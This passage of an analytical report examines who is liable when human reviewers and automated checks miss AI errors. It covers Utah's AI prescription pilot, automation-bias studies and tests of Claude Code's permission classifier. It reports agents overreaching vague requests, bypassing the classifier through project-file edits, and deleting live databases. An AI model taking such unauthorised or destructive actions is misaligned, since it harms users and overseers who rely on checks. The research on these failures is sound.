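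The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review. More fundamentally, the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A doctor who read the AI's notes on the metformin patient would have seen a routine request from a woman who reported no change in her health, and would probably have agreed to it. High agreement in Phase 1 therefore doesn't show that the AI gathers enough information.

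After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page of updates on the pilot. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

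The state called the excess caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. But every escalation takes a doctor's time, so a company that pays its doctors would seem to save money by escalating less.

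### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April that it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. It argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without this reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately.

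The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed and that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it began. Its main reason for refusing was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". That was a good answer in April, but doctors stop reviewing every renewal for any group of drugs that moves to Phase 2. The board only advises the department, so it couldn't stop the pilot itself. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

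The FDA hasn't stepped in either. It has signalled that it doesn't plan to, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission, ABC News reported. Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The FDA's inaction also doesn't give Doctronic the protection that Medtronic had against Riegel, which comes from premarket approval.

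### An insurance policy and a $200 cap

The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) praised Utah's pilot for closing "the accountability loop" by making companies carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's clinical output. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies may insure themselves instead. The agreement that Doctronic signed in October 2025 contains no insurance clause.

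In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) listed these disclaimers among the pilot's open problems.

The terms could have made the insurance nearly worthless to patients, because a liability insurer pays only what the company legally owes. If a patient who had paid no fees lost $400,000 and a court upheld the cap, Doctronic's insurer would owe $200, however large the policy. A court might well have refused to enforce such terms, as a California court did with the hospital waiver in *Tunkl*, but the patient would have had to contest them first.

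In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice disclaimer and stop applying the cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship to AI renewals. It reasoned that the company was in practice exercising clinical judgement. The office now tells the public that participants may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. This restriction protects injured patients more than the insurance requirement alone, because it preserves the claim that the insurance is meant to pay.

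### After October 2026

ABC News reported in July that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. But Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase 1 after seven months. By then, the pilot had produced no evidence of what happens when the AI renews a prescription that no doctor has seen.

The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and any extension needed a decision from the office. By 23 November, the Utah Department of Commerce had announced new pilots and outside evaluators on its news page, but no extension for Doctronic.

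Utah has meanwhile gone beyond renewals. In September 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne creams to adults for the first time. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

- A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
- For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily.
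- After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

The state has set stricter conditions for pilots that start new treatments. Before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance, they must have agreed with the AI at least 95 percent of the time, and the AI must not have missed any case that its fixed rules should have stopped. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement rate would have fallen below the 95 percent threshold, although its 97 percent rate after second opinions would have met it. Any severe injury must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and doctors must go back to approving every prescription in advance.

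If Doctronic's agreement lapses without an extension, Utah's ordinary licensing rules apply to it again. The named doctors would lose their protection for any later prescription renewals that the AI authorised alone, and patients harmed during the pilot would keep their right to sue.

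## Could the person on watch have prevented the harm, and who gets blamed?

Utah's prescribing pilot and Europe's Level 3 cars rely on a person to deal with whatever the system passes on. Blaming that person for a harm assumes that doing the job properly would have prevented it. If the gate had escalated the metformin request, the doctor might have looked up the hospital result, or might have approved the renewal in a few seconds because it was the twentieth request of the evening. Researchers have measured how often people in this position catch an error and how harshly others judge them when they don't.

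### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code used to ask users for permission by default, but most now get auto mode instead. Before making that change, Anthropic tested how well people review the agent's commands. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

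The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures on where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

| | The automated check blocked it | The automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **The tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **The tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most for conditional autonomy because it shows the commands the check missed. In auto mode, all 116 would have run without anyone being asked. When people were asked, they stopped six, or about 5 percent. So in this study, someone who complained that a human should have reviewed a missed command would have been right about one time in 20.

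Testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Boredom is the obvious explanation, though some of the drop may be because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

The study shows that approving commands one at a time is a weak safeguard, even when the danger is visible in the text and the reviewers are professionals. It can't show how often developers would catch the same commands in their own projects. Unlike testers, who lose nothing if a command deletes a database in a test environment, developers have a lot to lose and know which files matter. But they may be in more of a hurry and have no evaluator to impress. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful.

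Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Low detection rates also matter in court. In the earlier design defect example, the stricter threshold was worthwhile only if doctors caught at least about 31 percent of the dangerous requests they received, more than twice the testers' rate.

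### Prompts, plans and plain language

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. They may still be reviewing them carefully, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work.

Part of the difference must come from taste, since a developer can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, but few people have a preference about a command that lists files. Still, a plan explains what the agent is trying to do and comes at a natural pause, so the user has a reason to think about it and time to do so. A single command arrives in the middle of other work and often makes little sense alone.

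*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems treat repeated approval as a possible sign of fatigue instead of a preference. It also suggests making clearer what the consequences of an action are and whether the user can undo it. However, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Turning the prompts off is a deliberate choice, so it is easier to hold someone responsible for that than for misreading the fiftieth prompt.

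People can do much better when the questions are clear and few. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action, described in plain language, stopped 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions.

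They had an easier job than Anthropic's testers because they had only 18 prompts to read, and more than a third of those were for actions that went too far. Some of their approvals also weren't really mistakes. For example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind.

Another group in the same experiment worked under conditional autonomy, in which a model handled eight routine actions alone and escalated the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46 percent of the time, so being spared the routine prompts did not make them stricter.

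A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than the people who decided on each action individually. Yan kept recruiting for this group after random assignment ended, which weakens the comparison somewhat, but the result is still a warning to any organisation that treats being asked for approval as a safeguard in itself.

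### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors have more training than these participants and have licences they could lose. They still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9 percent.

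After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, averaged over all six patients. Both groups received correct advice on three of them, so if the planted errors caused the whole gap, they lowered the doctors' scores by about 28 points on the other three. Using the chatbot was optional. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

Experience only partly protects people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The researchers had invented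 the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures don't carry over directly to hospitals. Radiologists who use a system that is nearly always right might trust it even more.

People may also fail to notice that the AI has misled them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants diagnosed 62.5 percent of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40 percent when it was wrong, but their confidence did not rise and fall with the AI's accuracy.

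Unlike ordinary AI advice, an escalated request comes with a warning that something may be wrong. Such warnings seem to help. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained planted errors. Some also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

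The traffic light works only if the other models can detect the problem. None of them had access to the metformin patient's hospital result, so the doctor would probably have seen a green light.

### Drivers who get no warning

Drivers have the same difficulty, with less time to recover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how people take over from a car that has been driving itself. It defines takeover time as the time between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one earlier analysis, the average across studies was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average in reports from real cars was about 1.1 seconds, which was shorter than in simulators.

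Drivers can move the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road. Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, and some researchers found that this left them with a poor grasp of their surroundings. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time averaged about 8.7 seconds. The ten seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 guarantees in an ordinary handover therefore seem adequate for a typical driver. Some drivers take far longer than average, which is why the car must also be able to stop by itself. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

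In all of these experiments, the car prompted the driver to take over, but when a system misses a danger, the driver has to notice it without help. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 2026) studied this in a simulator with 45 people, who each drove the same city commute five times over about ten days. The car had Level 2 automation, so they had to watch the road throughout. It drove reliably and warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any half minute. A tablet with videos and a quiz was within reach.

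Then the system failed without warning, while its display still showed it as active. The researchers called the drivers' behaviour "alarming", given that the car had been monitoring their eyes, as current rules require. In one of the two studies, the car had sometimes reached its limits on earlier drives and asked the driver to take over. Nkusi and colleagues concluded that these requests kept drivers more attentive and helped them intervene better.

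This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that people get worse with every prompt. Occasional requests that matter probably keep people alert, while dozens of routine ones make them less attentive. A driver has to respond to a takeover request and learns from it that the system has limits, but a developer who gets another harmless command learns that prompts can be ignored.

The results also support the argument that Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, had a job that demanded more attention than most people can sustain while monitoring a car that nearly always drives well. But streaming a television show for the whole trip is much worse than letting one's mind wander, and the results don't excuse it.

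### Is it careless to miss what most people miss?

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were obvious to anyone who read them, so 910 of the 1,053 testers could be called careless. A court could agree, since reading a command before approving it is not much to ask.

Reviewing 50 prompts in a row carefully is much more to ask of a person than reviewing one. Someone who resolves to pay attention can still drift without noticing. The deployer can reduce this risk in advance by sending fewer prompts, rewriting them in plain language or giving reviewers shorter shifts. If a clinic knows that its doctors catch one planted error in seven and still treats their approval as the patient's main protection, the clinic deserves more blame for the next missed error than the doctor on call.

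I think this holds even when the doctor was somewhat careless, since the clinic could predict that somebody would be. The doctor's share of the blame should depend on whether the lapse went beyond what the job makes likely. A doctor who approved a renewal for a patient with a recorded allergy to the drug would have a much weaker excuse than one who approved the metformin request.

### Who people blame when both drivers err

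People don't always divide blame according to control. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In each crash, one driver steered and a second was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the one that made it. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more. On a 100-point scale that combined ratings of blame and of causing the death, they rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies. The gap was 11 points when the crash appeared in a realistic newspaper article, and less than 3 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The bias seems to be real but may be small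 in the population that juries come from.

Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was supposed to be monitoring it. A fully automated car that failed to swerve got 75.6 points of blame, but the car got 59.5 when a human monitor also failed to act. A maker could therefore reduce the blame it attracts by adding a supervisor, even one who can do very little. This may be part of how a moral crumple zone forms.

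Awad and colleagues expected juries to be too lenient with carmakers in such cases. The Benavides jury was not lenient with Tesla, but its members had heard far more evidence about the company than a survey participant reads.

### The radiologist who disagreed with the AI

How much blame a radiologist gets can depend on what the AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in NEJM AI, with more than 1,300 people acting as jurors. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

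| What the mock jurors read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing: no AI was involved | Over 56 percent |
| It also missed the bleed | 50 percent |
| It also missed the bleed, and they learned how often its negative results are wrong | One-third |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75 percent |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time and was equally free to avoid it, so if blame depended only on control, the four figures would be about the same. Some of the difference is reasonable, because an AI that flags a scan gives the radiologist a reason to look again, and ignoring a warning is worse than never getting one. But the lead author, Michael Bernstein, suspects that people also think of AI as magic that gets everything right. If so, they would treat its finding as proof that the bleed was easy to see.

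Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises a later study by members of the same team, which varied how the radiologist worked. The 282 mock jurors read that the radiologist had wrongly overruled an AI that flagged the scan. Nearly 75 percent thought a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, had failed in their duty of care. The figure was 53 percent for a radiologist who had also read the scan before seeing the result. Negligence depends on the care taken, and reading the scan twice showed more care even though it did not help the patient.

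Judging doctors partly by whether they agreed with the AI gives them a reason to defer to it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people in the United States and Germany about a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The doctor had given either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy, with or against the AI's advice. The Americans rated how reasonable this was on a seven-point scale:

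| | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor gave the standard dose** | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| **The doctor gave the unusual dose** | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by about 0.4 points, whichever dose the doctor chose. German doctors, whose profession supplies the experts that German courts rely on, also gave their lowest rating to a colleague who rejected the AI's advice and departed from standard care.

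An effect of this size wouldn't decide many cases. But holding reviewers responsible is supposed to make them scrutinise the AI, and the effect works against that purpose. A doctor who wrongly overrules the AI may face more blame than one who wrongly goes along with it.

### What 136 clinicians thought

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 clinicians who prescribe drugs in the United States, three-quarters of them physicians, about who should answer for an AI that does the same. Each read four scenarios in which an AI issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction to the drug.

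| Scenario | The AI's confidence | Did it escalate? | The clinician's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | No | None: the AI didn't report its confidence |
| 2 | High | No | None: the AI didn't report its confidence |
| 3 | Low | Yes, and it reported its confidence | Agreed and recorded why |
| 4 | High | Yes, and it reported its confidence | Agreed and recorded why |

The respondents rated how responsible each of five parties was, from 0 to 5. On average, they held the organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than the individuals (the clinician and the patient) in all four scenarios. The difference was least clear-cut when an unsure AI had escalated and the clinician had agreed. They rated clinicians who agreed with the AI 0.16 points more responsible when it had been unsure than when it had been confident. That fits the idea that responsibility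 should grow with the chance to make a real decision.

The metformin renewal most resembles the second scenario, in which a confident AI acted alone. Respondents held the AI company 0.29 points more responsible there than when an unsure AI acted alone. LaRocco and colleagues suggest that clinicians regard a confident mistake as the more serious design failure, even though an unsure AI that acts anyway has disregarded the only warning it had.

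The comparison between organisations and individuals understates how responsible respondents held clinicians, because it averages the clinician with the patient, whom they held least responsible throughout. The clinician alone could still have scored as high as any organisation. The caption to the paper's chart makes an exception for cases that the AI escalated. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system and, like the American Medical Association, have an interest in having others held liable. Several wrote that they feared liability would fall on them by default.

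Two-thirds of the clinicians said they would not permit AI prescribing without a calibrated system for escalating doubtful cases. Only 5.3 percent wanted AI companies to be mainly responsible for setting the threshold for escalation. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies that include patients together got 59.5 percent, though none of them won a majority alone. At the metformin clinic, the maker suggested the threshold and the medical director kept it, which few of these clinicians would have wanted.

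They are willing to answer for cases they have reviewed, but they assume they would review them well. The survey did not test whether they would accept the same responsibility if they had less time than they wanted or had never met the patient. An on-call doctor working through a queue faces both problems.

All these experiments on blame use short fictional cases, and a few added facts might change the answers. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, an experiment on a legal decision, lists several additions it didn't test, including telling participants that the AI lacked crucial information, which was the problem in the metformin case.

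### Planting errors in real queues

A field trial could settle much of this by planting errors among the requests that doctors review every day. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice them.

Suppose the clinic adds five fake dangerous renewals a month to the 100 or so that its gate escalates, and blocks them from reaching a pharmacy. If the doctors catch 36 of the 60 they see in a year, their true catch rate is probably between 48 and 72 percent, which is precise enough to distinguish good review from the 13.6 percent catch rate in Anthropic's study. A maker with 500 clinics could also vary the conditions at random, for example by giving some doctors longer queues or a plain-language reason for each escalation.

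The trial should also send doctors some requests that the gate rated safe, with invented dangerous ones among them. Only this would show whether a person would have caught the gate's misses. Doctors should know that the clinic tests them this way, but not when. If that makes them more careful, the clinic has a good reason to continue the tests after the trial ends.

A trial's results depend heavily on which errors it plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake. People may well have the same weakness. If so, a trial that planted only wrong doses would make doctors look better at protecting patients than they are. It would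 also have to include patients like the woman on metformin, whose file looks normal because a result is missing. It should count false alarms too, which Litvak did not do, because a doctor could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

The results would give courts a benchmark. A doctor who misses an error that nine in ten doctors catch was probably careless, but if only one in ten catch it, the fault lies mainly with whoever relied on doctors to catch it. A clinic's lawyers may advise against running the trial, because a low catch rate would be evidence against the clinic in the next lawsuit. Regulators could overcome this reluctance by requiring such trials before an AI is allowed to act alone.

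## How often is a judgement of safe wrong?

A gate's error rate matters a lot because people catch few of its mistakes. It also affects whom we blame. If a gate rarely errs and its maker tested it well, a miss may just be bad luck. If nobody measured the rate, somebody was probably careless, and if a reasonable design change would have lowered it, the gate may be defective.

The approval check in Claude Code is a good gate to examine because both Anthropic and outside researchers have measured its errors.

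### What the check examines

Most of what the agent does never reaches the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three groups of actions:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | It goes ahead unexamined |
| Editing files inside the project folder | It goes ahead unexamined, because developers can review and undo such edits later |
| Everything else, such as running commands, using the web or changing files elsewhere | A second model, the classifier, examines it first |

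The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its commands returned. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to allow an action. But if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell where the agent got the job's number.

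More than twenty rules define what the classifier should block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier returns no decision, Claude Code blocks the action, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

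### Seventeen percent and 0.4 percent

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature in March as a research preview. The company had tested the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it stopped 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. The check also missed 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

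With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

The two rates apply to different groups of actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 50 of them are dangerous. The check misses 17 percent of the 50, or about 8, and stops 0.4 percent of the other 9,950, or about 40. The figure of 50 is only an assumption, and the results change a good deal with it:

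| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Misses | False alarms | How many "safe" ratings are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 1 | 40 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 50 | About 8 | 40 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 500 | 85 | 38 | 1 in 110 |

In the middle row, the check lets through one in six dangerous actions, but only one in 1,200 of the actions it rates as safe is dangerous. A maker will prefer to quote the second figure, but it depends mostly on how often the agent tries something dangerous. Anthropic's tests don't measure that rate, because the company collected the 52 cases separately.

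Anthropic could have made the check stricter. The first stage alone missed only 6.6 percent of the overreaching actions, but it stopped 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. If 50 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, using only that stage would stop about five more of them and add about 800 false alarms, or roughly 155 for each extra dangerous action stopped. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to make one more attempt, so the stricter check might be worthwhile for an agent that can delete a company's database.

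### Reading consent into a vague request

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, after a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy, and the classifier treated the request as permission. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

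People make this mistake too. Someone asked to clear out a garage may throw away a box the owner wanted to keep. But most people would ask before throwing out something that looked valuable, and an AI has the same reason to ask when its safety gate detects a danger.

Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to the current documentation, an approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch (a separate line of work on the code) that the agent will overwrite. A rule like this doesn't guarantee much by itself. The March instructions already included a similar one, that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

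Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier should then block any push. But the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time, and when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, it may drop the message that set the limit. Anthropic warns users about this and recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

### An independent test with 81 percent misses

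*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how the check handles vague requests. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks that involved cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, or deleting old branches and stored files. Some requests named the exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each task, the researchers had a list of the items the agent was allowed to touch, and they placed similar, off-limits items beside those.

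The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the list allowed, and the check let 115 of those (81 percent) through. The check also stopped 22 of the 111 permitted actions.

This rate is so much higher than 17 percent mainly because the tasks were much harder to judge. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which the agent had overstepped by accident, while Ji and colleagues deliberately made the limits unclear. They say the two rates aren't directly comparable.

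The test also counted actions that the classifier never saw. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project's list of stored files instead. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so all 51 edits that went too far counted as misses. Without them, the classifier missed 64 of the remaining 91 actions, or 70 percent. In many companies, editing such a list wouldn't delete anything, so this part of the result partly reflects how the researchers built the test. But some companies do control their servers through files in a project folder, and there an edit that went too far could take effect without the classifier checking it.

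The remaining 70 percent is still bad, especially because Anthropic lists "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job" among the requests where the check should stop the agent from going too far. In the test, the check missed 17 of 22 excessive branch deletions and 17 of 32 excessive job cancellations.

### The same tasks in November

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of three coding agents. This time they counted only the actions that reached each agent's check.

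| Agent | Misses | False alarms | Tasks that ended with a forbidden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 13 of 128 |
| Codex, from OpenAI | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 54 of 128 |
| Qwen Code, from Alibaba | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 24 of 128 |

None of the checks blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Claude Code did the least damage mainly because its agent attempted far fewer forbidden actions. A more careful agent can therefore prevent a lot of harm even if the check on its actions is poor.

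These misses may not all have been the check's fault. In 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had looked up. For instance, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying whose files. The researchers' answer key allowed only the user's own, but nobody had given the check that rule.

When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the miss rate on the same actions fell to 8 percent for Claude Code, 20 percent for Qwen Code and between 20 and 26 percent for Codex. False alarms fell to 2 or 3 percent. The researchers then reran the tasks from the beginning with the extra sentence, and no agent attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

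A user who leaves out such a sentence therefore bears some responsibility for what follows. But a sensible new colleague told to "delete the old files" would not assume that this included other people's files. We can expect a gate to stop a deletion when it can't determine who owns the files.

Some of Codex's misses are harder to excuse. In one run with the limits stated, its check rated 30 of the forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. In nearly every case, the reasons it gave included that the effect was small or reversible. The check had identified that the user probably hadn't agreed, but the way OpenAI combined the two ratings still allowed the action.

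### When the gate can't see the effect

Clear instructions don't help if a command does more than the user knows. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who told Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command, which also overwrote the project's source code. In another case, a database update that the user had requested also deleted three tables. These tests used a non-default classifier, but a better model would have the same difficulty, because the text of the command gave no sign of the damage. The metformin clinic's gate failed in a similar way, because the hospital result wasn't in the clinic's records.

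To address this, the researchers first ran each command in an isolated copy and showed the approving model a short report of what had changed. In both cases, the report contained enough evidence to block the command. The trial run added about half a second to each command that the model allowed, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. In a design-defect lawsuit, a claimant could point to this as a cheap alternative, at least for commands that can run safely in a copy.

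### Models that overrate their own accuracy

The clinic's gate depends on its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models can make this kind of estimate. They had eight models predict four kinds of human decision for which they already knew the answers: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

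When the models got a hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be, their implicit thresholds for acting ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Those last two would tend to escalate even if they were certain to be right. GPT-5-mini tended to act until the chance of error reached about 47 percent, compared with the clinic's limit of 2 percent.

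Next, the researchers removed the hint and used how often each model escalated to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 conditions (66 percent). Their actual accuracy averaged between 75 and 80 percent, while their implied estimates ranged from 76 to 97 percent.

Averages can hide large errors in calibration. GPT-5-mini's overall implied accuracy was 80 percent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent. But its implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some toxic comments. A company that checked only the overall figure before using the model to moderate comments would let through many more errors than it expected.

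Better instructions helped some models. The researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, and counted how often it made the better choice by that measure. The instruction alone raised this only from 62 to 64 percent, but adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 79 percent. GPT-5-mini went from 65 to 87 percent with both changes.

After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen was right close to 100 percent of the time when it was given the hint. Without the hint, it invented an accuracy figure, usually too high, and was right about 84 percent of the time. So training can teach a model to weigh the consequences correctly, but somebody still has to measure how often it is wrong. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a deployer would have to test that for its own task.

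### Two databases deleted by mistake

In April 2026, a coding agent was working on a test copy of the systems at PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. It reportedly acted on the live system instead, deleting the company's database and backups. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that three months of customer data disappeared in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed him.

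In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook another live database for a test one and destroyed it. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the model then reported the loss and blamed itself. Backups saved only part of the data.

The agent's admission of guilt didn't help anyone who had lost data. In both cases the loss fell first on the people using the agent, and at PocketOS also on the car-rental businesses it served. They would have trouble recovering the money from the agent's maker, because product liability law rarely covers a company's lost data. Unless a contract entitles it to more, the deployer is likely to pay for most of what its backups can't restore.

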